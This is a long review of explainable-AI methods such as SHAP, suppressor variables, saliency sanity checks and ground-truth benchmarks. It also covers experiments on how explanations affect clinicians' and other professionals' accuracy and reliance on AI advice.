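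Counterfactuals do better when they are guaranteed to describe the nearest change that would alter the decision. "An applicant like you with debts of 3 would be approved" gives the outcome for only one record and doesn't show how similar records would be treated. If the lender can guarantee that no nearer change would succeed, the applicant also learns that every record closer to her own would be refused. Most search software offers no such guarantee, because it stops at the first good answer it finds.

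SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients become informative when the slope can change only at a limited rate, so a lender could publish such a limit alongside the explanation. But the definitions of "simple" and "informative" are odd. Trees with a depth limit of 1,000 count as simple, although no person could follow one that deep, and an explanation counts as uninformative unless it rules something out with certainty. An engineer who sees a message header at the top of a list of scores has good reason to look further, even if no proof connects the score to other inputs. Günther and colleagues accept this, calling explanations useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data, and leave a probabilistic version of the theory for later work.

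Suppose a lender's records contain salary and taxable income, which are almost copies of each other. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on salary, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on taxable income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same for both models, and always decide which of the two features ranks higher. The proof is four lines long and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. A lender using only one model can still rank that model's features faithfully. But if a scientist trains a model on patient records and reports that one of two closely related genes "matters most", another training run may reverse the ranking.

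### Suppressor variables

Even a score that describes the model perfectly can mislead someone who wants to learn about the target. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a doctor who measures blood glucose to test for diabetes in patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simulated data, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (carbohydrates eaten) + 40 (if diabetic) + random noise

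A good model for predicting diabetes uses what patients ate, even though this has no connection with whether they are diabetic, because a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading. For a reading of 130, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 10 grams of carbohydrates, 21% if they ate 60 grams, and less than 0.01% if they ate 110 grams. Patients who ate a lot therefore tend to get negative Shapley values for carbohydrates, as if a large breakfast protected them from diabetes.

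Carbohydrate intake is therefore a suppressor variable, meaning that it helps only by removing noise from the glucose reading. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that suppressors undermine most uses of attribution. They propose a minimum requirement, called the statistical association property, that a method give nonzero scores only to features statistically associated with the target.

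Their simplest example has a target Y and two features. Let Y be +10 or −10, and let X₂ be +4 or −4, chosen independently. X₂ could be a disturbance that lowers the reading of an instrument, and X₁ the reading:

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which cancels the disturbance and returns Y without error. Both features average zero and both weights are 1, so each marginal SHAP score equals the feature's value:

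| Y | X₂ | X₁ | Output | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +4 | 6 | 10 | +6 | +4 |
| +10 | −4 | 14 | 10 | +14 | −4 |
| −10 | +4 | −14 | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| −10 | −4 | −6 | −10 | −6 | −4 |

In the first row, X₂ gets 4 of the 10 points, but someone who knew only that X₂ was +4 would know nothing about Y, because X₂ scores +4 just as often when Y is −10 as when Y is +10.

The effect of changing X₂ on the output depends on where the change is made. If an analyst changes X₂ from 4 to −4 in the first row's input and leaves X₁ at 6, the output drops from 10 to 2. If someone changes the disturbance itself from 4 to −4, the instrument's reading becomes 10 − (−4) = 14. The model then computes 14 − 4 = 10, as before, and Y is also unchanged. Changing the reading X₁ by hand would alter the output but not Y, because X₁ is a consequence of Y, not a cause. X₁ is associated with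 the target, so its score satisfies the statistical association property, but that doesn't mean a doctor or a borrower could usefully change it.

The values in the table favor conditional SHAP. The sign of X₁ already reveals Y, so conditional SHAP gives X₁ the full 10 points and X₂ none. Suppose instead that X₂ can be +10 or −10. When Y and X₂ are both 10, X₁ is 0, which by itself leaves Y undecided. Conditional SHAP then gives each feature 5 points, while marginal SHAP gives all 10 to X₂, the suppressor.

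### Which methods fail

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out how a range of methods behave in a similar problem with random noise. The target is +1 or −1. The informative feature is the target plus noise, and the suppressor is a second noise signal correlated with the first. In one of the paper's illustrated settings, where the correlation is 0.8, the formulas give the informative feature a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor a weight of −0.71, so keeping only the feature with the largest absolute weight would discard the informative one.

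| Method | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | its weight, −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass scores backwards through a network | its weight, in their standard forms |
| LIME | a coefficient roughly proportional to its weight |
| SHAP, marginal | −0.71 times its value |
| SHAP, conditional | usually non-zero, and dependent on the other feature too |
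| Integrated gradients | non-zero unless its value matches the baseline |
| Nearest counterfactual | a change to the suppressor as well as to the informative feature |
| Partial dependence plot, a curve of the average output at each value of a feature | a sloping line |
| Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled | non-zero |
| Pixel flipping, the loss of accuracy when one feature is removed | non-zero |
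| Pattern, FIRM and M-plots | zero |

Researchers often check whether an explanation is faithful with tests like permutation importance and pixel flipping, the last two of the failing methods, but such tests can't catch this problem. In the X₁ + X₂ example, replacing X₂ with its average of 0 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 16, so a method that gives X₂ a high score passes the test.

The methods in the last row use the data as well as the model. Pattern, for example, scores a feature by its covariance with the output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the X₁ + X₂ example, the covariance is 100 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) pursues the same aim for models that aren't weighted sums.

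These proofs use two features and a linear model. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and if a feature carries a little information of its own and also removes noise, its correct score is unclear. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread and give lighting and weather in photographs as examples, but they provide no count. The results establish that a high score doesn't prove a connection with the target, but they don't show how often a high score in a working system belongs to a suppressor.

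### Is a score of 4 wrong?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the score of 4 is correct. The model computes X₁ + X₂ and responds equally to both, so a score of zero for X₂ would misrepresent the calculation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish explanations "true to the model" from those "true to the data", and argue that a refused borrower needs the first kind.

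Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with the population average. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. The arithmetic of a weighted sum nearly guarantees this, because setting the feature with the highest marginal score to its average lowers the output most. The test measured only the model's prediction, so it doesn't show that borrowers who made such changes would default less. For finding the genes behind a drug response, the researchers preferred conditional values, which recovered more of the 40 genes they had used to simulate the response. But as the case with X₂ = 10 shows, conditional values can also give credit to a feature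 unrelated to the target.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who ask for explanations usually want more than a description of the function a model computes. They compare three users. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs only needs to know which features the model uses, which attribution can help show. A physician wants to know whether a clinical model relies on something with no biological relevance. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. For the physician and the regulator, it matters why the model uses a feature.

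The hiring case shows how a correct attribution score can mislead someone. Let Y be a candidate's ability, and let X₂ encode group membership as +4 for one group and −4 for the other. Let X₁ be a test that underrates the first group by 4 points and overrates the second by 4. The model X₁ + X₂ corrects the test, and its output is unrelated to group membership. A regulator who sees that group membership has a score of 4 may order the company to remove it. The model would then rank people by the raw test, on which the first group averages 8 points less than the second, although the groups are equally able. Another model could give group membership the same score because it discriminates, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model is correcting a bias or discriminating.

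This reply is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on SHAP's arithmetic being wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already separated two meanings of "important": influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the target. Many readers think SHAP's defenders mean a relation to the target when they mean influence on the decision.

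The statistical association property also has a weakness. Let X₁ and X₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let Y be their product. Neither feature alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. Any method with the property must score both features at zero, as Pattern does. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, and propose a version of Shapley values that relies on a known causal diagram. Their concession weakens the claim that the property is necessary for scientific discovery, since researchers looking for genes that act only in combination would need a method that violates it.

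### Readable models have the same problem

The model in the X₁ + X₂ example is fully transparent, since it only adds two features with weights of 1, but a reader can still wrongly conclude that X₂ is connected with Y. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the idea that linear models, additive models and decision trees are self-explanatory. People usually read a weight as the amount of evidence a feature contributes, but this reading assumes that the features are independent of one another. Keeping only a few features makes a model easier to investigate, but any of them may be a suppressor.

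This weakens only one part of Rudin's case for readable models. A defence lawyer can still see from her four-line list how the model uses a defendant's sex, but not why sex helps to predict arrest.

Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so an accurate model has to adjust each reading for age. If normal pressure rises with age and high pressure is a sign of the disease, an additive model's age curve will slope downwards. A doctor who sees the whole curve could still wrongly conclude that older patients are less likely to have the disease.

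## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

Haufe and colleagues invented their blood-pressure example, so they knew that age had nothing to do with the disease. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a hospital's real model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps, describes the difficulty for photographs. A researcher might mark the bird in each picture as the correct answer, but a network may recognise birds partly by their background, and a heatmap that accurately showed this would score lower. Researchers therefore build cases in which they control the answer, run an explanation method on them, and compare its output with that answer.

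The "correct" explanation can mean the features responsible for the target in the data or the features that influence the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws this distinction, which is the same as the one between explanations "true to the data" and "true to the model". A benchmark's scores mean little unless the reader knows which kind of explanation its designers treated as correct.

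### Scrambling the model

The simplest tests check only whether an explanation changes when the model changes, so they don't require knowing the full correct explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the old ones. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmap as the original network, they reasoned, the heatmap did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

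Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM and which Selvaraju and colleagues used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears, also failed. Both produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

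This was a useful warning against judging heatmaps by eye, but later work has corrected some of the conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a sound method may produce a map of the digit for both a trained and an untrained network. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen list. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. The method therefore does depend on the model, but on ordinary photographs of a single centred object, its maps can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing.

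Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found faults in the test. Maps of pure random noise get excellent scores because two noisy maps don't resemble each other, and this helps plain gradients, which are noisy. Scrambling from the output end also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can respond to it either, so an accurate heatmap should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see whether the high-scoring regions mattered to the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They cite other work in which integrated gradients passed the original check once researchers kept the plus and minus signs.

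Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. One averages each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes much of the noise. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes. With averaging, the largest gap between methods' similarity scores fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore explains some of the original differences, but apparently not most of them.

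Researchers still use the check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it without the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to a weather-forecasting model, where maps from integrated gradients became almost uniform after full scrambling. The paper warns that passing the check does not establish scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. If a lender's software passes, the lender knows that the scores depend on its model, but not that they are correct.

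### Planting the answer

A stricter test uses data in which the features an explanation should pick out are known. Rick Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images in two classes for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The images combine a signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners, which depends on the class, with a disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners, which doesn't. A model can use the upper-right pixels, called suppressors, to subtract the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how often each explanation method scored a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, which guessing would do half the time.

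Even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 60%. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern and related methods came close to 100%. Permutation importance gave more weight to the upper-right corner, which carries no information about the class, than to the lower-left corner, where the signal is undisturbed. This matches the algebra of suppressors. SHAP's defenders could again reply that the classifier does use the upper-right pixels.

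Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure the correct explanation on the trained model itself. They start with cartoon birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and reduce them to silhouettes. To measure how much the wings matter, they delete them and record how far the network's output falls. They include birds with missing parts in the training data so that a wingless bird is not an unusual input. For time series, they trace each silhouette's outline as a sequence of distances from its centre. For tables, they use three numerical features with 100 steps each and measure importance by lowering one feature by a single step. The scores below show how much each method's division of importance overlaps with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE covers random parts of the input, and LORE derives rules from cases near the one it explains.

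| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |

No method does well on all the data it was tried on. Kernel SHAP may have done so badly on time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 points in the sequence as a separate feature. The differences between methods on silhouettes mean little, because scores varied far more between images than between methods. On a second measure, of how well a method distinguishes relevant areas from irrelevant ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, the same as chance. LIME had divided each picture into regions beforehand, which separated the bird from the background, but it couldn't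 tell which part of the bird mattered.

The benchmark favors the gradient, which scores 0.98, because lowering a feature by one step in a hundred and recording the change in output is very nearly the definition of a gradient. In the earlier example, the model's output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, a tiny reduction changes nothing, so this benchmark would count the gradient's score of 0 as correct and integrated gradients' score of 1 as a mistake. Deleting the input altogether, as the researchers do with wings, would make integrated gradients correct and the gradient wrong. Integrated gradients' lower score on the table may therefore show only that it measures something other than the effect of a small change.

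Tests with known answers have also exposed a weakness in research on networks' internals, because a sparse autoencoder can evidently reproduce a network's values well from the wrong components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial network values by adding together a few directions at a time from a stock of 3,200, then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the values. But three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

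On real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, the same researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had tied to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. One restricted version had some room to learn, because its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scrambled the language model itself and, in many settings, got interpretability scores similar to those for the trained one. A high average interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network uses. These results don't refute a circuit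 that researchers have confirmed by changing values inside the network.

### Shortcuts, planted and real

Engineers often want an explanation to reveal that a model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a scanner's marking that accompanies a disease in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested feature attribution, concept methods and rankings of influential training records, assuming that the reader of the explanation did not know what to look for. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)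 concluded that some methods may detect unknown cues, and proposed a common measure for comparing methods.

Explanations have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. Haufe and colleagues cite Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who discovered with the help of explanation methods that an image classifier relied on a watermark. Lapuschkin's team called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

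A watermark is easy to check because it is visible, occupies one place in the picture, and is clearly not part of the photographed object. Someone with access to the model can cover the watermark, or paste it onto another photograph, and run the model again. The words "Posting" and "Host", which the newsgroup classifier relied on, were similarly easy to check. In such cases the explanation only has to suggest where to look. A blur, by contrast, affects the whole background, so a heatmap has no particular spot to mark. Attribution can also raise false alarms, so an engineer who doesn't run the model again may try to repair a model that had nothing wrong with it.

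### When methods disagree

Users of a real model have no planted answer, but they can compare methods with one another. The results often differ, which researchers call the disagreement problem. How serious it looks depends on the measure. Suppose two methods rank the features behind a loan refusal:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debts | income |
| 2 | income | debts |
| 3 | savings | age |
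| 4 | age | savings |
| 5 | time in job | time in job |

The methods pick the same two features as most important, but they put only one feature in five at the same rank. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.8. An engineer looking for suspicious features could treat the lists as equivalent, but an applicant who wants to know whether her income or her debts counted most would get opposite answers.

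Practitioners have had little help in choosing an explanation method. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues complained of a lack of principled guidelines and observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of heatmap methods. Tests of quality don't settle the choice, because there are too many of them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures in 41 families, and several studies that found widely used measures unreliable. Guided backpropagation's mixed results are typical, since it failed one test and did better than competing methods on another. Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can pick the measure that favours their own method, and that a company obliged to explain a decision can pick the explanation it prefers. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations directly.

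Two explanation methods contradict each other only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. If they give Ana's income different scores because they use different baselines, the disagreement is harmless.

### Robustness and refutation

Two proposals from 2025 try to assess explanations without knowing the correct one. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025) borrow a principle from laboratory science, that a result deserves more trust if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. They call this explanatory robustness. Because several methods might agree on something false, Schuster and Boge first require each method to be robust on its own, meaning that it gives consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases. Consistency alone is not enough either, since an edge detector would treat similar photographs consistently while ignoring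 the model.

Agreement between attribution methods is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and popular methods have much in common. For example, gradients, LIME and marginal SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor in a linear model because their scores depend on its weights. A reviewer would learn more by combining an attribution score with a different kind of test, such as rerunning the model with the feature changed.

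Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heatmap is a measurement, while an explanation is a hypothesis in plain language that predicts what a model will do with new cases, such as "the model calls any animal in a meadow a cow". A good hypothesis is open to criticism, regardless of its proposer's reputation, and hard to vary, so that replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would ruin its predictions.

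They tried this on a published model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope slides. Drawing on earlier analyses of the model, they put together an explanation and tested three of its claims. They moved a small window across a slide so that each new patch included more of the feature in question:

- Well-formed glands should lower the risk score. In the example they show, adding healthy glands raised it, and they often found very high scores for such tissue.
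- Immune cells should lower the score. Adding them raised it in the example, although many other regions with immune cells scored low.
- Tumour cells mixed with fat cells should raise the score. They did so consistently, in one example from 6 to 11.

Most heatmaps never undergo a test like this, which could show that they are wrong. But the experiment is less controlled than overwriting one value inside a network, because shifting the window to include new tissue on one side also removes some from the other.

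Schirris and colleagues compared whole explanations by giving them to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. GPT-4o had also described 132 image patches, and it used each explanation with those descriptions to predict whether the risk model would score each patch high or low. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5. A deliberately irrelevant explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55. A simple one, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, scored 0.62, and so did the detailed explanation. On the 29 patches with the most extreme risk scores, the three scored 0.60, 0.77 and 0.79. The method could separate a sensible explanation from nonsense on those 29 patches, but it couldn't show that the detail added anything. The researchers had picked the patches by hand, and 29 are too few to detect small differences. GPT-4o's errors may also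 have hidden real differences between the explanations.

### From artificial cases to real models

Failure on an artificial case is stronger evidence than success. If a method gives a high score to an irrelevant feature in an 8-by-8 image, where the researcher knows everything about the data, that single counterexample refutes the claim that its high scores always indicate relevance. Success shows only that the method works under the conditions of the test, and Haufe and colleagues accept that no set of benchmarks can cover every realistic situation.

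A researcher who plants a signal in the training data may still not know whether the trained model uses it, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that researchers can therefore trust planted answers only in models they have built by hand. But handmade models are also the least like networks with millions of weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what their trained model responds to, although their answer depends on how they change the input. They recommend using artificial tests in addition to evaluations in real applications.

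Benchmark scores also don't show how often a method fails in practice. A method that succeeds on 60% of images designed around a suppressor may have a different success rate on chest X-rays, where suppressors may be rarer or weaker. Some researchers make their tests more realistic by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans. A hospital could similarly add a faint mark to some of its own scans, train a copy of its model on them, and see whether its explanation software finds the mark. This would test the software on nearly the same network and images that its doctors use, but only for the kind of mark the hospital thought to add.

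## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

Even if the hospital's explanation software finds the planted mark, a doctor who sees the heatmap on a busy shift must still notice that the highlighted area is unrelated to the disease and overrule the model. Only experiments on people can show how often doctors do this.

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare AI advice that includes the explanation with the same advice without it. If they instead compare doctors who get advice and explanations with doctors who work alone, the first group may do better simply because the advice is good.

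### The average effect of adding an explanation

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled both comparisons from 27 articles. All the tasks had right and wrong answers, and each study gave different people different kinds of support. Haag expresses the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
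|---|---|---|---|
| no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| the advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with advice and explanations does better than about 70% of people who work alone. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who get only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. The advice therefore seems to provide nearly all of the benefit.

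Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as doubtful random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The upper ends of these intervals are also small, which is good evidence against a large average benefit on tasks like these.

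Haag found moderate variation between studies, but five unusual results accounted for most of it, and removing them left the average at 0.10. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and chance could easily explain the gaps between them.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals and examples. The experiment they consider most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, and the counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and the experiment compared the explanations only with one another, so it can't show that any of them is better than no explanation.

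### A trial with sound and biased advice

An average over all cases can also hide opposite effects for good and bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed a trial, published in the medical journal JAMA, to separate the two. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

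Clinicians had a baseline accuracy of 73.0% on two vignettes without AI advice. In six others, an AI model rated the likelihood of each disease. Three used a reasonably accurate model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to also see a heatmap of the X-ray areas that the ratings were based on.

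The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The trial therefore directly tested the idea, found in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, that clinicians who can review a model's logic can catch its mistakes.

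The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the recovery may be due to chance. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI. With the accurate model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the intervals with and without heatmaps overlap heavily.

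The heatmaps in this trial worked technically, because they highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray when the model was using the wrong evidence. An engineer who saw the bones highlighted could have run the model again on younger patients, but a clinician had to work out from a coloured patch that the model was in effect estimating the patient's age and treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour gives a similar reason for the result, which is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it.

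### Favourable and null results

Other experiments on professionals range from clear gains to almost none. The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy compared with AI advice alone.

| Participants and task | Change in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, faulty products | +7.7 | yes |
| Radiologists, varied diagnoses, advice from a language model | +7.2 | yes, but the advice also differed |
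| Radiologists, lung lesions | +4.7 | yes |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | +2.8 | yes |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma | +0.9 | no |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain tumours | +0.8 | no |

The two melanoma results come from the same research group. Its system looks for signs that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the image. Unlike a heatmap, it also names them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to diagnose images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. If explanations had no effect, chance alone would produce a final change at least this large about a third of the time. The clinicians'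 confidence in their own diagnoses nevertheless rose by 12%, and their trust in the system by 18%.

For its next experiment, the group used a more accurate system, showed only the system's highest-confidence explanation, and stopped asking participants to rate their confidence and trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when shown only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when also shown the explanation. With the explanation, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the gain amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

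The weakness of this experiment is that all the doctors diagnosed the images with the plain advice first and then, at least two weeks later, the same images in the same sequence with explanations. Any benefit from practice or a second look therefore counts as a benefit of the explanations. The researchers reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but cite evidence from radiology. Giving half the doctors the explanations first would have avoided the problem. Because of this problem, Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support.

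The neurosurgeons also worked through their conditions in a fixed order. Ud Din and colleagues report that the neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The heatmaps prompted some changes of mind, and 31% of those changes were wrong. The explanations came later in the order both here and in the first melanoma study, so practice should have favoured them, but neither study found a significant gain.

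The best results for heatmaps come from visual inspection. Julian Senoner and colleagues tested them on workers at an electronics factory, who made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects, and on radiologists, who made 5,650 judgements about lung lesions in chest X-rays. In both experiments, the comparison group had AI advice without heatmaps. Heatmaps suit these tasks because they can mark the defect itself, and the person inspecting can then check that spot. They were less suited to Jabbour's trial, in which clinicians had to decide which of three diseases had caused a patient's breathing to fail, because no single spot on an X-ray is enough to decide that.

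### Reasons written by a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases to diagnose. One group worked without AI. The other three each received output from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

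Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only its diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received more accurate diagnoses.

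Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, but the difference was not significant. The second check separates the effects more cleanly but discards some of the cases where AI support made the most difference. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect written reasons to help, but the benefit is probably smaller than 7.2 points.

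### Agreement is not review

People can err by rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice. Researchers call the second error overreliance. Appropriate reliance, which was also DARPA's aim for its users, avoids both errors. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error has become rarer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations change a reviewer's behaviour as follows:

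| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that the reviewer follows | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice that the reviewer overrules | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 82 |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 80 | 90 |

Accuracy rises by six points only because the reviewer follows the model more often and the model is usually right. The reviewer actually catches fewer of the model's mistakes. A reviewer who accepted all of the model's advice without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, more than the careful reviewer without explanations, but would catch no mistakes. The row about wrong advice is the one that matters to an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused.

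The first melanoma study had a similar pattern. Explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the system from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. Chanda and colleagues found that chance could explain the second increase, so this result doesn't prove that explanations made overreliance worse, but it is no evidence that they helped clinicians catch errors.

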